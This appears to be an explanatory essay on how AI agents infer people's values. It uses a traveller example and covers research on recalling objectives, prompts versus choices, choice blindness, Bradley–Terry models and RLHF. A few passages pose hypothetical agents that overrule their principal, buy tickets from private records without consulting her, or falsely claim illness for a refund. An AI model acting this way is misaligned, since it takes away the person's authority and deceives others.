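# Inferring the values of people who cannot state them: evidence, methods and respect for autonomy

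## What does it mean to infer a person's values, and what is the ethical question?

Inferring a person's values means working out what matters to them from indirect evidence, such as their choices, their answers to small questions or the way they have lived. People do this when someone has not fully said what matters to them, or cannot. Parents do it for infants, relatives for unconscious patients, and travel agents for clients. Designers of AI agents, systems that carry out a person's tasks with little supervision, now face the same problem, because an agent needs a goal and the person it works for rarely gives it a complete one.

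Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys the cheapest ticket, which is nonrefundable and has an extremely long layover. The traveller would have ruled out that layover if she had thought of it. The agent has no conflicting aims of its own and follows her instruction exactly, but the instruction leaves out something she cares about.

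The traveller is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf an agent, human or machine, acts. A preference is a ranking of one option over another. For example, she might prefer a 24-hour journey at $1,500 to a 45-hour journey at $1,300. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it records that one option is better but not why. The reasons come from a person's values, which are what they take to matter, including the standards by which they judge their own wants. Someone who craves a cigarette and wishes they didn't is using a value to judge a preference. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values more precisely as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Wanting an aisle seat in order to get off quickly is instrumental, whereas people usually want to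 be at a sister's wedding for its own sake.

Tan and colleagues argue that preferences without reasons are a poor guide to new options. The traveller might prefer the shorter journey because she sleeps badly in airports, or because she has a meeting the morning after she lands. If an airline now offers a 20-hour stop in Tokyo with a free hotel room, the offer may suit her well if her reason was sleep, but it is useless if her reason was the meeting. An agent that has only her ranking of the first two itineraries cannot tell whether the offer suits her.

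Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to reveal preferences or values, whether or not it asks about them directly. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with a travel agent who begins by asking clients for a memorable experience from a past trip. When some clients described a meal in Paris, she concluded that food was very important to them. A narrow query is a small, well-defined question, such as a choice between two options, used to infer something wider. For example, "Would you pay $200 to save twenty hours?" asks about one trade, but the agent uses the answer to put a price on the traveller's time in general.

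Such inferences can be extended to decisions about the far future. *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, an online discussion of work at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, quotes a proposal that starts with what a person would like to happen to them over the next 24 hours and whom they would trust to decide after that. The default delegate is a near-future version of themselves. Each delegate then picks another, and after many handovers the chain is meant to reach delegates wise enough to judge the far future, which the original person could not do.

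### Six things an agent could aim at

Even if we know that the agent should serve the traveller, we still have to decide what it should aim for. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible aims, mostly considering the case of one person and one agent.

An agent aligned with *instructions* does what its principal tells it to do, as the traveller's agent did. Gabriel illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. An agent aligned with *expressed intentions* would do better, because it would understand "cheapest" as a travel clerk would, to mean the cheapest flight that a sensible person would take. This requires a good grasp of language and custom, and Gabriel thinks it may also require a grasp of the person's preferences and values. But people don't have intentions about everything,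 and the traveller has probably never formed one about whether nine hours in Auckland is worth $150. An intention can also rest on a mistake. For example, she may mean to leave a day early because she has forgotten that the flight crosses the date line.

The agent could turn instead to her *revealed preferences*, the preferences it can infer from her past choices. Ten years of bookings might show that she always takes the one-stop flight, but many different sets of wants would produce that record. She might hate waiting, or her employer might have paid. Gabriel takes this problem from work on inferring goals from behaviour, and adds that past choices are a poor guide to situations a person has seldom met, especially emergencies. A deeper problem is that people want things that harm them, and people who have had little learn to want little, a point Gabriel draws from the economist Amartya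 Sen. If the traveller spent her twenties on the worst connections because she could afford nothing else, her bookings will look like those of someone who doesn't mind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, partly for this reason.

*Informed preferences* are what the traveller would want if she were rational and had the facts. They account for the layover, because she would have wanted another flight if she had known about it. But no one can observe an informed preference, so the agent has to correct the preferences it does observe, and somebody has to choose the correction. Information also doesn't guarantee good ends. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full knowledge and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, even a ruinous one.

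An agent aligned with a traveller's *interests* does what is objectively best for her. It might book a more expensive flight because her health is poor, or point out that she cannot afford the trip. Gabriel sees much merit in this approach, because people disagree less about the core of human well-being than about which goals are rational, and because such an agent would not help anyone harm themselves. But an action can be in the traveller's interest and still be wrong, such as falsely claiming that she is ill to get her a refund.

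The last target is *values*, which Gabriel uses to mean what the agent morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. If the traveller thinks flying seriously damages the climate, an agent with this target would weigh emissions, even though she didn't mention them and wouldn't benefit. Gabriel prefers this target because moral principles can let a person direct the agent while limiting what anyone may direct it to do. In everyday use, a person's values also include things like punctuality, thrift or a quiet life, and an agent that books flights needs this wider meaning.

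As we move from an agent that follows the traveller's instructions to one that serves her interests, the agent catches more of her errors and relies more on a judgment she did not make. An agent that only follows instructions will strand her in an airport, while one that serves her interests could overrule her about the whole journey and still count as perfectly aligned.

### Four kinds of principal

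How much this matters depends on why the person has not stated their values, and the reasons differ a great deal.

Some people have clear values but can't put them into words. One traveller in the study by Sun and colleagues had a sense of the kind of hotel she wanted but found it too abstract to turn into keywords or filters, so she browsed until she recognised it. She already had a preference that someone else could try to guess, and she could tell when a guess was right. This difficulty seems to be common. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, an AI model predicted people's later choices slightly better from their earlier choices than from instructions they had written for it.

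Other people have values that are vague or in conflict. Tan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may understand both options and still have no view on how much liberty is worth how much safety. An agent that scores each option with a single number has to assume an exchange rate between the two anyway. It is unclear what would make that rate correct, because the person could not have stated one even if they were more articulate.

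Other people once voiced their values but have lost the capacity to speak for themselves, through a head injury, for example, or advanced dementia. Relatives and doctors can consider what the person said and how they lived. Some people would like an AI system to do this. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in advance care planning (deciding ahead of time about one's care in serious illness), some participants imagined an agent that would insist on their wishes even if the family objected. One, recalling her husband's death, hoped it would spare her children guilt over not having tried to save her. It isn't always clear who belongs in this group, though. *The problem of value change* argues that people with dementia can still value things after they lose the capacity to make decisions, so what they care about now may differ from what they once wrote down.

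Finally, some people have never had the capacity. A newborn has made no decisions for anyone to reconstruct. Sim and Wrigley (2026) explain in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* that substituted judgment, deciding as the patient would have decided, cannot work as intended for someone who has not yet formed the relevant intentions. Not every adult with a severe lifelong disability is in the newborn's position, since some may show plain likes and dislikes. A United Nations committee on disability rights has called for the "best interpretation" of such a person's will and preferences to replace decisions about their best interests. In *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, Skowron (2019) reads this as a demand to include people in the ordinary practice of interpreting one another, even when communication is very hard.

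These categories describe a person's position on a particular question more than the type of person they are. The traveller may know what they want in a hotel but struggle to put it into words, be torn about whether to make the trip at all, and be unconscious in a Washington hospital a week later.

### Being right about someone and giving them a say

Suppose two agents each try to book the Washington flight. The first goes through the traveller's email, calendar and bank records and, without consulting her, buys the ticket she would have picked, which has one short stop. The second asks her a dozen questions, shows her the priorities it has inferred from her answers, lets her change them and waits for her approval. But because the questions focus on price, she gives price more weight than she normally would, and she ends up spending a miserable night on an airport floor. The first agent judged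 her values correctly but gave her no say, while the second misjudged them even though she controlled the procedure throughout.

So a decision can have accuracy without authority, or the reverse. Accuracy is a match between the values the agent attributes to a person and the values the person holds. Authority means that the person decides, or at least decides how the decision gets made. Authority seems to matter as more than a means to accuracy, because otherwise the traveller with the good ticket would have nothing to complain about.

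There are two reasons to doubt this. Sim and Wrigley point out that what a person would have wanted is not always what they would have consented to, because wants do not fully determine choices. The traveller might have wanted that exact ticket but held off buying it because her sister had not yet set the wedding date. Skowron gives a more troubling reason, describing a controlling carer who asks "are you really sure that you want to do that?" whenever the person acts independently, but never when they act in ways that deepen their dependence. If the person came to want less independence after some years of this, the carer's report of their wishes would be accurate, and checking its accuracy would not reveal any problem with how those wishes came about.

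Designers have started to measure the two separately. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate a phone, separates details an agent can infer from a user's history, such as their usual restaurant, from details it has to ask for, such as the size of tonight's party. An agent that guesses the party size loses marks for not asking, even if the guess is correct and the booking is right. It also loses marks for asking about things it could have inferred. The stated concern is user satisfaction rather than anyone's rights. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), an online survey of 289 American adults across 45 everyday and work scenarios, respondents' written comments leaned towards letting AI do a large part of a task while people kept oversight, approval or the final decision. This is some evidence that people want a say as well as a good result, but it cannot show that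 they have a right to one.

A person can have a say without being asked about every choice, and an agent who always had to ask would be of little use. A traveller who says "Book whatever you think I'd like", and means it, has decided to let the agent guess without asking. It matters whether she gave that permission, how far it extends, and whether she can withdraw it.

Autonomy is a person's governing of their own life by their own decisions and values. Decisions and values usually go together, but an agent that infers a person's values can act on them without any decision by that person. Philosophers disagree about how much autonomy survives when this happens. The ethical question is under what conditions a person still governs what an agent does in their name when it acts on values it has inferred. The inarticulate traveller can decide for herself once someone shows her the options. A patient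 with dementia may have stated their wishes years ago, about circumstances that have since changed. A newborn has never stated any wishes, and whoever decides for the child cannot do so on the child's authority.

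## How well can people say what they want?

To tell an agent what they want, people have to remember what matters to them, put it into words, and be right about it. Any of these can fail on its own. A traveller who forgets to rule out a long layover has a problem with recall, and a hotel guest who cannot describe the right room has a problem with wording. Someone who says they care only about price but always pays extra for a window seat may lack self-knowledge. A checklist might help the traveller and pictures might help the hotel guest, but neither does much for someone who is mistaken about what matters to them.

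### Forgetting half of what matters

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested recall in business students who were making, or had recently made, a decision that mattered to them. An objective was anything a student wanted to achieve by the decision, such as earning more or living near family. Each student first listed their objectives, then read a master list of about 30 possible ones, ticked those that mattered to them, and matched the ticked items to their own list. A ticked item without a match was an objective the student had left out and recognised only on seeing it.

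In the first study, 62 MBA students imagined choosing a business school again. On average they ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided, and 71% had left out at least one of the five they ranked highest. People might rank an objective highly just because they remember coming up with it, so the 70 executive MBA students in the second study did the ranking a week later. On average they had missed 7.7 of 14.3 objectives, and 35% had not written down the one they ranked first.

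The 28 students in the third study were looking for summer internships. The researchers gave them a week to think, encouraged them to consult other people, and sent a reminder partway through. The students still missed, on average, 7.9 of 14.8 objectives. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had written down 7.4. In all three studies, people missed slightly more than half of their objectives, although the paper's abstract gives the proportion as "nearly half".

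Students may have started to care about some objectives only when they read them on the master list. It is hard to read "allows me to meet interesting people" and say that it doesn't matter. To check whether students would call anything important, Bond and colleagues added an invented objective about mentoring other employees to the internship ratings. It scored only 2.9, so the students were not rating everything as important. But this doesn't tell us whether they cared about meeting interesting people before they read the phrase, and some psychologists think that people form many preferences only while answering. Laziness is a less likely explanation. If some students had written too little, those with the shortest lists should have recognised the most new items, and they did not.

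One of the researchers, Ralph Keeney, had seen something similar outside the classroom. In the mid-1990s he interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen acquisitions, to find out what it should aim for. He spent about an hour with each, prompting them about customers, shareholders and their own careers, and then sent them a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 objectives, but the average executive had mentioned 14, and only one had mentioned more than half. The managers agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted. But a group's agreement is weaker evidence about any one member than what that person ticks privately on a form, so the Seagate case supports the student studies but adds little to them.

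Bond and colleagues did not test whether these omissions lead to worse decisions. When a person chooses for herself, the omissions may not harm her decision, since seeing the options will often remind her of what she left out, but an agent that has only her list gets no such reminder.

### What helps people remember

In a later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney investigated why people leave out objectives when asked to list them. They asked students to list their objectives in buying a poster, showed them a master list, and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said they had thought too narrowly, 36% said they had not thought hard enough, and only 6% said they could not put their objectives into words.

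People can be wrong about why they forgot something, so the researchers also sorted each master list from their earlier data into four categories. Students had thought of many objectives in one category and very few in another. In the first business-school study, they averaged 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst, compared with the 1.84 and 1.36 that an even spread would have given. This fits the students' own account. Someone who starts by thinking about their career will think of more career objectives and may never consider where they would like to live.

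Giving people sample objectives made them miss more of their own. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, those who first saw four examples, such as "school reputation", left out an average of 10.8 objectives that they later ticked on a master list, compared with 7.9 for students who started with a blank page. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Students given category headings such as "personal costs" wrote more, but missed just as many items on the master list as students without headings.

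In the largest experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests to add to the list. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt.

| Request | Objectives added, on average | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
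| Warning, then add any others | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any others under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning alone increased the number of additions fivefold. Students rated the additions about as important as their original objectives (7.23 against 7.28), which suggests that those told to find nine more were not just padding their lists. Most students evidently had more objectives than they had realized.

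An agent that ends its questions with "Anything else?" is making the request in the top row of the table, and it learns very little from a "no". It would do better to say that most people leave out half of what matters to them, then ask for five more things. Bond and colleagues recommend that people write their own list first, then try to double it, and only then look at anyone else's list, so that other people's ideas do not crowd out their own.

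### Putting it into words

The experiment by Ellis and Huang tested how well people could put their preferences into words more than how well they could recall their past choices, because participants could look at those choices as they wrote. The researchers asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a certain payment or an 80% chance of a larger one. Participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them, and finally made 13 new choices. They had a reason to write carefully, because an agent's decision might determine their bonus.

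Two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict the new choices. One had only the person's 13 earlier choices and was right 74% of the time. The other had only the prompt and was right 71% of the time. This difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, at less than half a choice out of 13. An agent with no information about the person was right 65% of the time, so the prompt added six percentage points and the choices added nine.

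Two choices were enough to match the accuracy of a prompt, provided they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose unusual attitudes to risk. Two choices from the easy pairs brought accuracy only to 68%, presumably because almost everyone answers those the same way.

Ellis and Huang tested whether the prompts did worse because language is a poor medium for this sort of preference. They gave Claude each participant's 13 choices and the instructions the participant had received, and had it write a prompt on the person's behalf. An agent that saw only this new prompt was right 73% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of the agent that saw the choices. So the information could be put into words, but the participants had not managed to do it. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. Participants were much more likely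 to use words like "highest" and "chance", while Claude was much more likely to use "expected" and "value".

Accuracy also depends on which model writes the prompt. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, it reached only 71% accuracy with its own prompts, no better than with the human ones. It reached 74% with Claude's prompts.

This places the difficulty in the writing, but people can write a poor prompt for several reasons. Some participants may have lacked the vocabulary. Others may not have spotted the pattern in their own choices, or may have stopped soon after the compulsory minute on the writing page. Claude had no private knowledge of the participants and worked from the same 13 choices they could see. They failed to describe their own record well, but an agent could draft that description for them to correct.

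Results also varied widely between people. Choices predicted better for 46% of participants, the prompt for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Much depended on how closely a person's choices followed expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain payment to an 80% chance of a larger one. If both probabilities are cut to a quarter, the options become a 25% chance of the smaller payment and a 20% chance of the larger. Under the theory, the person's preference should not change, but many people switch to the larger payment. Among participants who showed no such departures from the theory, the prompt and the choices predicted about equally well. Each departure, up to a maximum of four, lowered the accuracy of the prompt by 4.1 points and that of the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from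 the theory have more complex preferences, which are harder to describe but no harder to act on.

Participants could not tell which method suited them. Each had to pick one of the two agents to choose on their behalf. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Letting people decide whether an agent learns from their words or their behaviour gives them a say, but this evidence suggests it will not make the agent more accurate.

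This experiment favours choices as evidence because it tested how well the agents predicted further choices. Someone who wrote "never let me gamble" and then gambled would count as having described herself badly, though she might have been describing how she wished to behave. This probably matters little for lotteries with small prizes, but it would matter a great deal for food, alcohol or spending. When agents had both a prompt and choices, and the two conflicted, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. A person who switches from one company's model to another's may therefore unknowingly change how much their own words count.

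### Knowing one's own reasons

If people could explain their choices, their reasons would help an agent judge options they have never seen. Psychologists have long doubted that people can do this. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to their higher mental processes. In its best-known experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When they explained their choice, none of them mentioned position, and they talked instead about differences between the stockings.

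It isn't clear how far this result generalises. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about. There is also a simpler reason to be cautious about applying the result to people's values. The participants chose between identical stockings and did not know that being on the right-hand side of the table had influenced their choice. That position is not something people value, so they can overlook its influence and still know whether they care more about softness or price.

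In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested how well people know what influences their choices. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or between pairs of films, each described in a table of nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then rated how much each feature had counted. The researchers compared these ratings with estimates of each feature's influence based on the choices. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. When the researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, they guessed a correlation of 0.44 on average.

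About half of the participants choosing homes relied on a single feature, which made their task easy, but the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Participants might also have worked out their priorities by looking back over their own choices, as an outsider would. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers did reasonably well, but clearly worse than the people who had made the choices, so people seem to know something about their priorities that their behaviour does not reveal.

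They knew less about how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their method, such as counting advantages or relying on one decisive feature, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others.

These participants had help that people rarely get in ordinary life. The table listed every feature, so they had nothing to recall, and the scale spared them from finding words. The researchers had also told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. With this help, most people could say how much each feature mattered to them. The business students, who started from a blank page, could not name half of what mattered to them. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the people were different, but it suggests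 that when people describe their priorities, forgetting is a bigger obstacle than a lack of self-knowledge. If so, an agent could learn a good deal by first helping someone list what matters to them and then asking how much each item matters.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Other experiments seem to show a deeper failure. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected to only 13% of these swaps at the time. In many other cases they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can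 Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) connected it to Nisbett and Wilson's claims about introspection, which they thought no experimental programme had followed up.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on the kind of judgment that companies use to train AI systems. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better answer in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to explain why they had picked it. Participants identified only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 did not identify any. One participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and the sun, the participant praised it as "specific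 and accurate".

Wu reports the other 91% of swaps as undetected. We know only that participants did not object to them, and people can notice something without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They asked 41 people to choose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, swapped eight choices for each person, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Of the 138 swaps that had passed without a clear objection, participants picked out 115, and they seldom picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they had not objected to.

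Some participants kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error. Of the ten who never objected, nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of those ten also said that they had explained why they "chose" the picture in front of them. This weakens a common argument for choice blindness, because it shows that people can give reasons for a choice they know they didn't make.

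The evidence was weaker when Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, as the original experiment had. Participants later picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass. Their pupils widened even at swaps they never identified, but this does not prove awareness, and another research team had attributed a similar response to mental effort without awareness. Asking people after revealing the trick might also prompt them to reconstruct what must have happened. A computerised replication with 32 people in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, avoids that problem. Participants objected to 17% of swaps at the time, close to the original rate. But three-quarters of the participants mentioned a swap either during the task or when asked afterwards whether there had been any problems.

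Petter Johansson, who led the original study, told the British Psychological Society that interviews with his participants had ruled out reluctance to speak up as the explanation. He may be right about his own experiment, because it used a skilled card trick and unfamiliar faces, and people who remember a face poorly may well be fooled. The computer versions are a better guide to Wu's experiment, which also took place on a screen. Some of Wu's participants probably missed the swaps, while others noticed but said nothing. Participants gave reasons that fitted their original answer in 34.5% of the swaps and clearly described the substitute in only 21%. Most of the other reasons were too vague to classify. Across the whole experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong, and nine of them described the swaps afterwards although they had never objected to one.

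Choice blindness is weak evidence that people do not know what they prefer, but better evidence that they will give a fluent reason when asked, whether or not it was their reason at the time. An agent that asks people why they chose something will nearly always get an answer, and should check that answer against their other choices before relying on it.

Wu thinks it makes no practical difference whether people fail to notice that their answer was swapped or notice and don't mention it, because the record ends up wrong either way. For training data, this is true only if something has corrupted the record, and nobody normally swaps people's answers on purpose. The argument is stronger when an agent shows someone a summary of the values it has inferred for them and treats their silence as approval. The summary may be wrong, and the person may say nothing because they assume the mistake was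 theirs or trust the system.

People do object more when they care about the choice. Grassi and colleagues cite one study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands noticed about 85% of the swaps, and another in which adults answering questions about their own misconduct noticed almost all of them. The traveller would probably protest if the agent told her she had picked the 45-hour journey, but she might well not correct a line in her profile saying that she "values affordability over comfort".

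## How is a goal built from answers to narrow questions?

People often find it easier to choose between two flights than to write down everything they want from a flight, so designers often build an agent's goal from choices. They pick a form for the person's utility function, a rule that gives each option a score. Then they ask the person to compare some options, find the version of the rule that best fits the answers, and use it to score options the person has never considered.

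### Putting a price on a layover

Suppose an agent needs to know how much the traveller minds waiting between flights. Its designers assume that her utility falls by one point for each dollar of the fare and by *w* points for each hour of layover:

u(flight) = −(fare in dollars) − w × (hours of layover)

The only unknown is *w*, the price she puts on an hour of waiting. The agent shows her two tickets that are identical except that one has a four-hour layover and costs less. She pays $80 extra to avoid the layover, but accepts it when the difference is $150. Avoiding four hours of waiting is therefore worth between $80 and $150 to her, so *w* is between $20 and $37.50.

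The agent then finds a ticket with a 20-hour layover. Multiplying by 20 gives a range of $400 to $750, so the agent would spend $400 to avoid this layover without asking her, and would never spend more than $750.

Very little of this goal came from the traveller. Her answers show that she would give up $80 to avoid a four-hour wait, but not $150. They don't show how bad she would find a fifth hour, or a twentieth. The designers assumed that each hour is as bad as the one before, and other assumptions fit her answers just as well.

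| Assumption about waiting | Value of avoiding 4 hours | Value of avoiding 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour is equally bad | $80 to $150 | $400 to $750 |
| Any layover costs her $60 in bother, and every hour is equally bad after that | $80 to $150 | $160 to $510 |
| Each hour is less bad than the last (the cost grows with the square root of the hours) | $80 to $150 | $179 to $335 |
| Each hour is worse than the last (the cost grows with the square of the hours) | $80 to $150 | $2,000 to $3,750 |

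More questions about four-hour layovers would narrow the ranges but would not show which row is right. The agent would learn more by asking about a long layover. If she refused to pay $380 to avoid a 20-hour wait, for example, that would be evidence against both the first row and the last.

The designers also assumed that only the fare and the waiting time matter. If the traveller hates landing at night, and the flights with long layovers happen to land at night, the agent will mistake part of that dislike for a dislike of waiting.

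### Allowing for inconsistent answers

This arithmetic treats each answer as exact, but people are inconsistent. If the agent asked again next week, the traveller might refuse to pay the $80. Designers commonly allow for this with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two utilities into a probability. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 to estimate the strengths of players, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Under the model, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

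P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If two options have the same utility, the person chooses each half the time. They choose A 73% of the time if its utility is one point higher, and 95% of the time if it is three points higher.

One dollar should not count as a whole point here, because nobody is that sensitive to a dollar. The designers therefore divide the utilities by some number of dollars, say 20. A smaller number would mean that they expect the traveller to be more consistent. For any value of *w*, the probability that she would give both of her answers is then

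σ((4w − 80) / 20) × σ((150 − 4w) / 20)

Statisticians call this the likelihood of *w*. It is 0.27 if an hour is worth $15 to her and 0.18 if an hour is worth $45. It peaks at 0.73 when an hour is worth $28.75, which would make avoiding the 20-hour layover worth $575. Values outside the original range are now unlikely instead of impossible. She may value an hour at $15 and have paid the $80 on impulse, but we cannot tell from her choices alone.

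With more comparisons, the likelihood has one term for each:

L(u) = σ(u(a₁) − u(b₁)) × σ(u(a₂) − u(b₂)) × … × σ(u(aₙ) − u(bₙ))

Here each *a* is the option the person chose and each *b* is the one they rejected. Fitting the model means finding the utility function that maximizes this product. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) uses the same product to learn one person's preferences, with a utility function that adds up a score for each criterion.

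Companies that train AI systems use it on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A neural network called a reward model replaces the utility function and learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quantity this training minimises as the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, where *r* is the reward model's score. Minimising this average has the same solution as maximising the product. The companies then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly.

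These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 to every score would not change them. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. An agent could rank every flight to Washington correctly and still have no evidence that the traveller would be glad to take any of them. To get that evidence, it would have to include staying at home among the options.

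The model also assumes that one score per option can explain all of a person's choices. Suppose the traveller prefers flight A to B because it is cheaper, B to C because the layover is shorter, and C to A because it lands before her meeting. No set of scores can reproduce this circle. If she makes each of these choices equally often, the model will give all three flights the same score, as if she had no preference between them. Fang and colleagues explain this limitation by counting how many numbers the model can adjust. With ten options it has only nine, but the options form 45 pairs, and a person could have a different probability of choosing the first option in each pair. Using so few numbers lets the model predict choices nobody has made, but it can also misdescribe people who judge an option differently depending on what it is compared with.

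### Choosing the next question

An agent that can ask only a few questions should pick ones whose answers it cannot predict. The usual measure of a question's value is expected information gain, the agent's current uncertainty minus its average uncertainty after the answer.

Suppose the agent treats every value between $20 and $37.50 an hour as equally likely and, for simplicity, trusts the traveller's answers completely. If it asks whether she would pay $115 to avoid a four-hour layover, either answer halves the range, a gain of one bit. If it asks about $145, there is a 93% chance she will refuse, and the expected gain is 0.37 bits. Asking about $60 gains nothing, because she has already paid $80.

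But learning more about the person doesn't always improve the decision. If the only alternative to the 20-hour layover costs $300 more, and the agent should pay it at every value in its range, a more exact figure wouldn't change the decision, provided that the linear rule is right. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for choosing investments that takes account of this. It keeps 200 guesses about how much the person cares about things like risk and fees, and each guess implies a ranking of the available portfolios. After every answer, the system gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it. It looks for the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about the ranking, with some corrections to keep it from favouring one kind of question too much.

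Answers to a few well-chosen questions can improve predictions of a person's views almost as much as answers to a full survey. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on American and British answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. The method summarises a person's answers as 32 numbers and uses them to adjust a language model's predictions of that person's other answers. It could choose from 131 questions and stopped after about eight on average, which gave 94% of the improvement in accuracy that the person's full set of answers would have given. One question gave 44% and two gave 70%.

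Eight answers can predict so many others because the method had learned from 3,956 other people which answers tend to go together. For example, people's answers about religion help predict their views on traditional morality and immigration. The method uses the eight answers to place a person relative to everyone else, then uses other people's answers to predict the rest. This is a reasonable way to guess, but it will tend to be wrong about someone with an unusual combination of views, such as a devout traditionalist who favours open borders.

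The percentages also make the gains sound larger than they are. VISTA was only 1.65 percentage points more accurate than a standard adaptive questionnaire, which recovered at most 42% of the improvement on the same survey. On a second survey, about medicine, science and general beliefs about the world, VISTA asked a quarter of the questions and recovered 62.5% of the improvement. When a person held the majority view on a question in that survey, adjusting the prediction to the person's inferred values reduced accuracy by 3.7 points. Xu and colleagues point out that survey answers predict behaviour only modestly.

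Every system of this kind has to stop asking questions at some point. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) describes a trade-off between how many questions a user must answer and how closely the result fits their preferences. VISTA stops when it expects the best remaining question to teach it less than a set fraction of what it expected to learn from the first. This rule is based on how much the system can still learn, which is not always what matters most to the person. For example, a traveller would probably want to be asked one more question if it would rule out a night on an airport floor.

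### Asking in conversation

A questionnaire covers only what its designers thought of. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, let a language model make up the questions as it went along. They recruited 388 people and gave each five minutes to explain their preferences in one of three areas: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some talked to GPT-4, which asked open questions, yes-or-no questions or questions about invented examples. Others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, and some in the article group labelled existing articles instead. GPT-4 then used each person's responses to predict their judgments of new cases.

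By the end, the conversations had produced better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the researchers also considered how quickly predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three areas, although the groups were too small to be sure of this for the moral questions. People found the conversations no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

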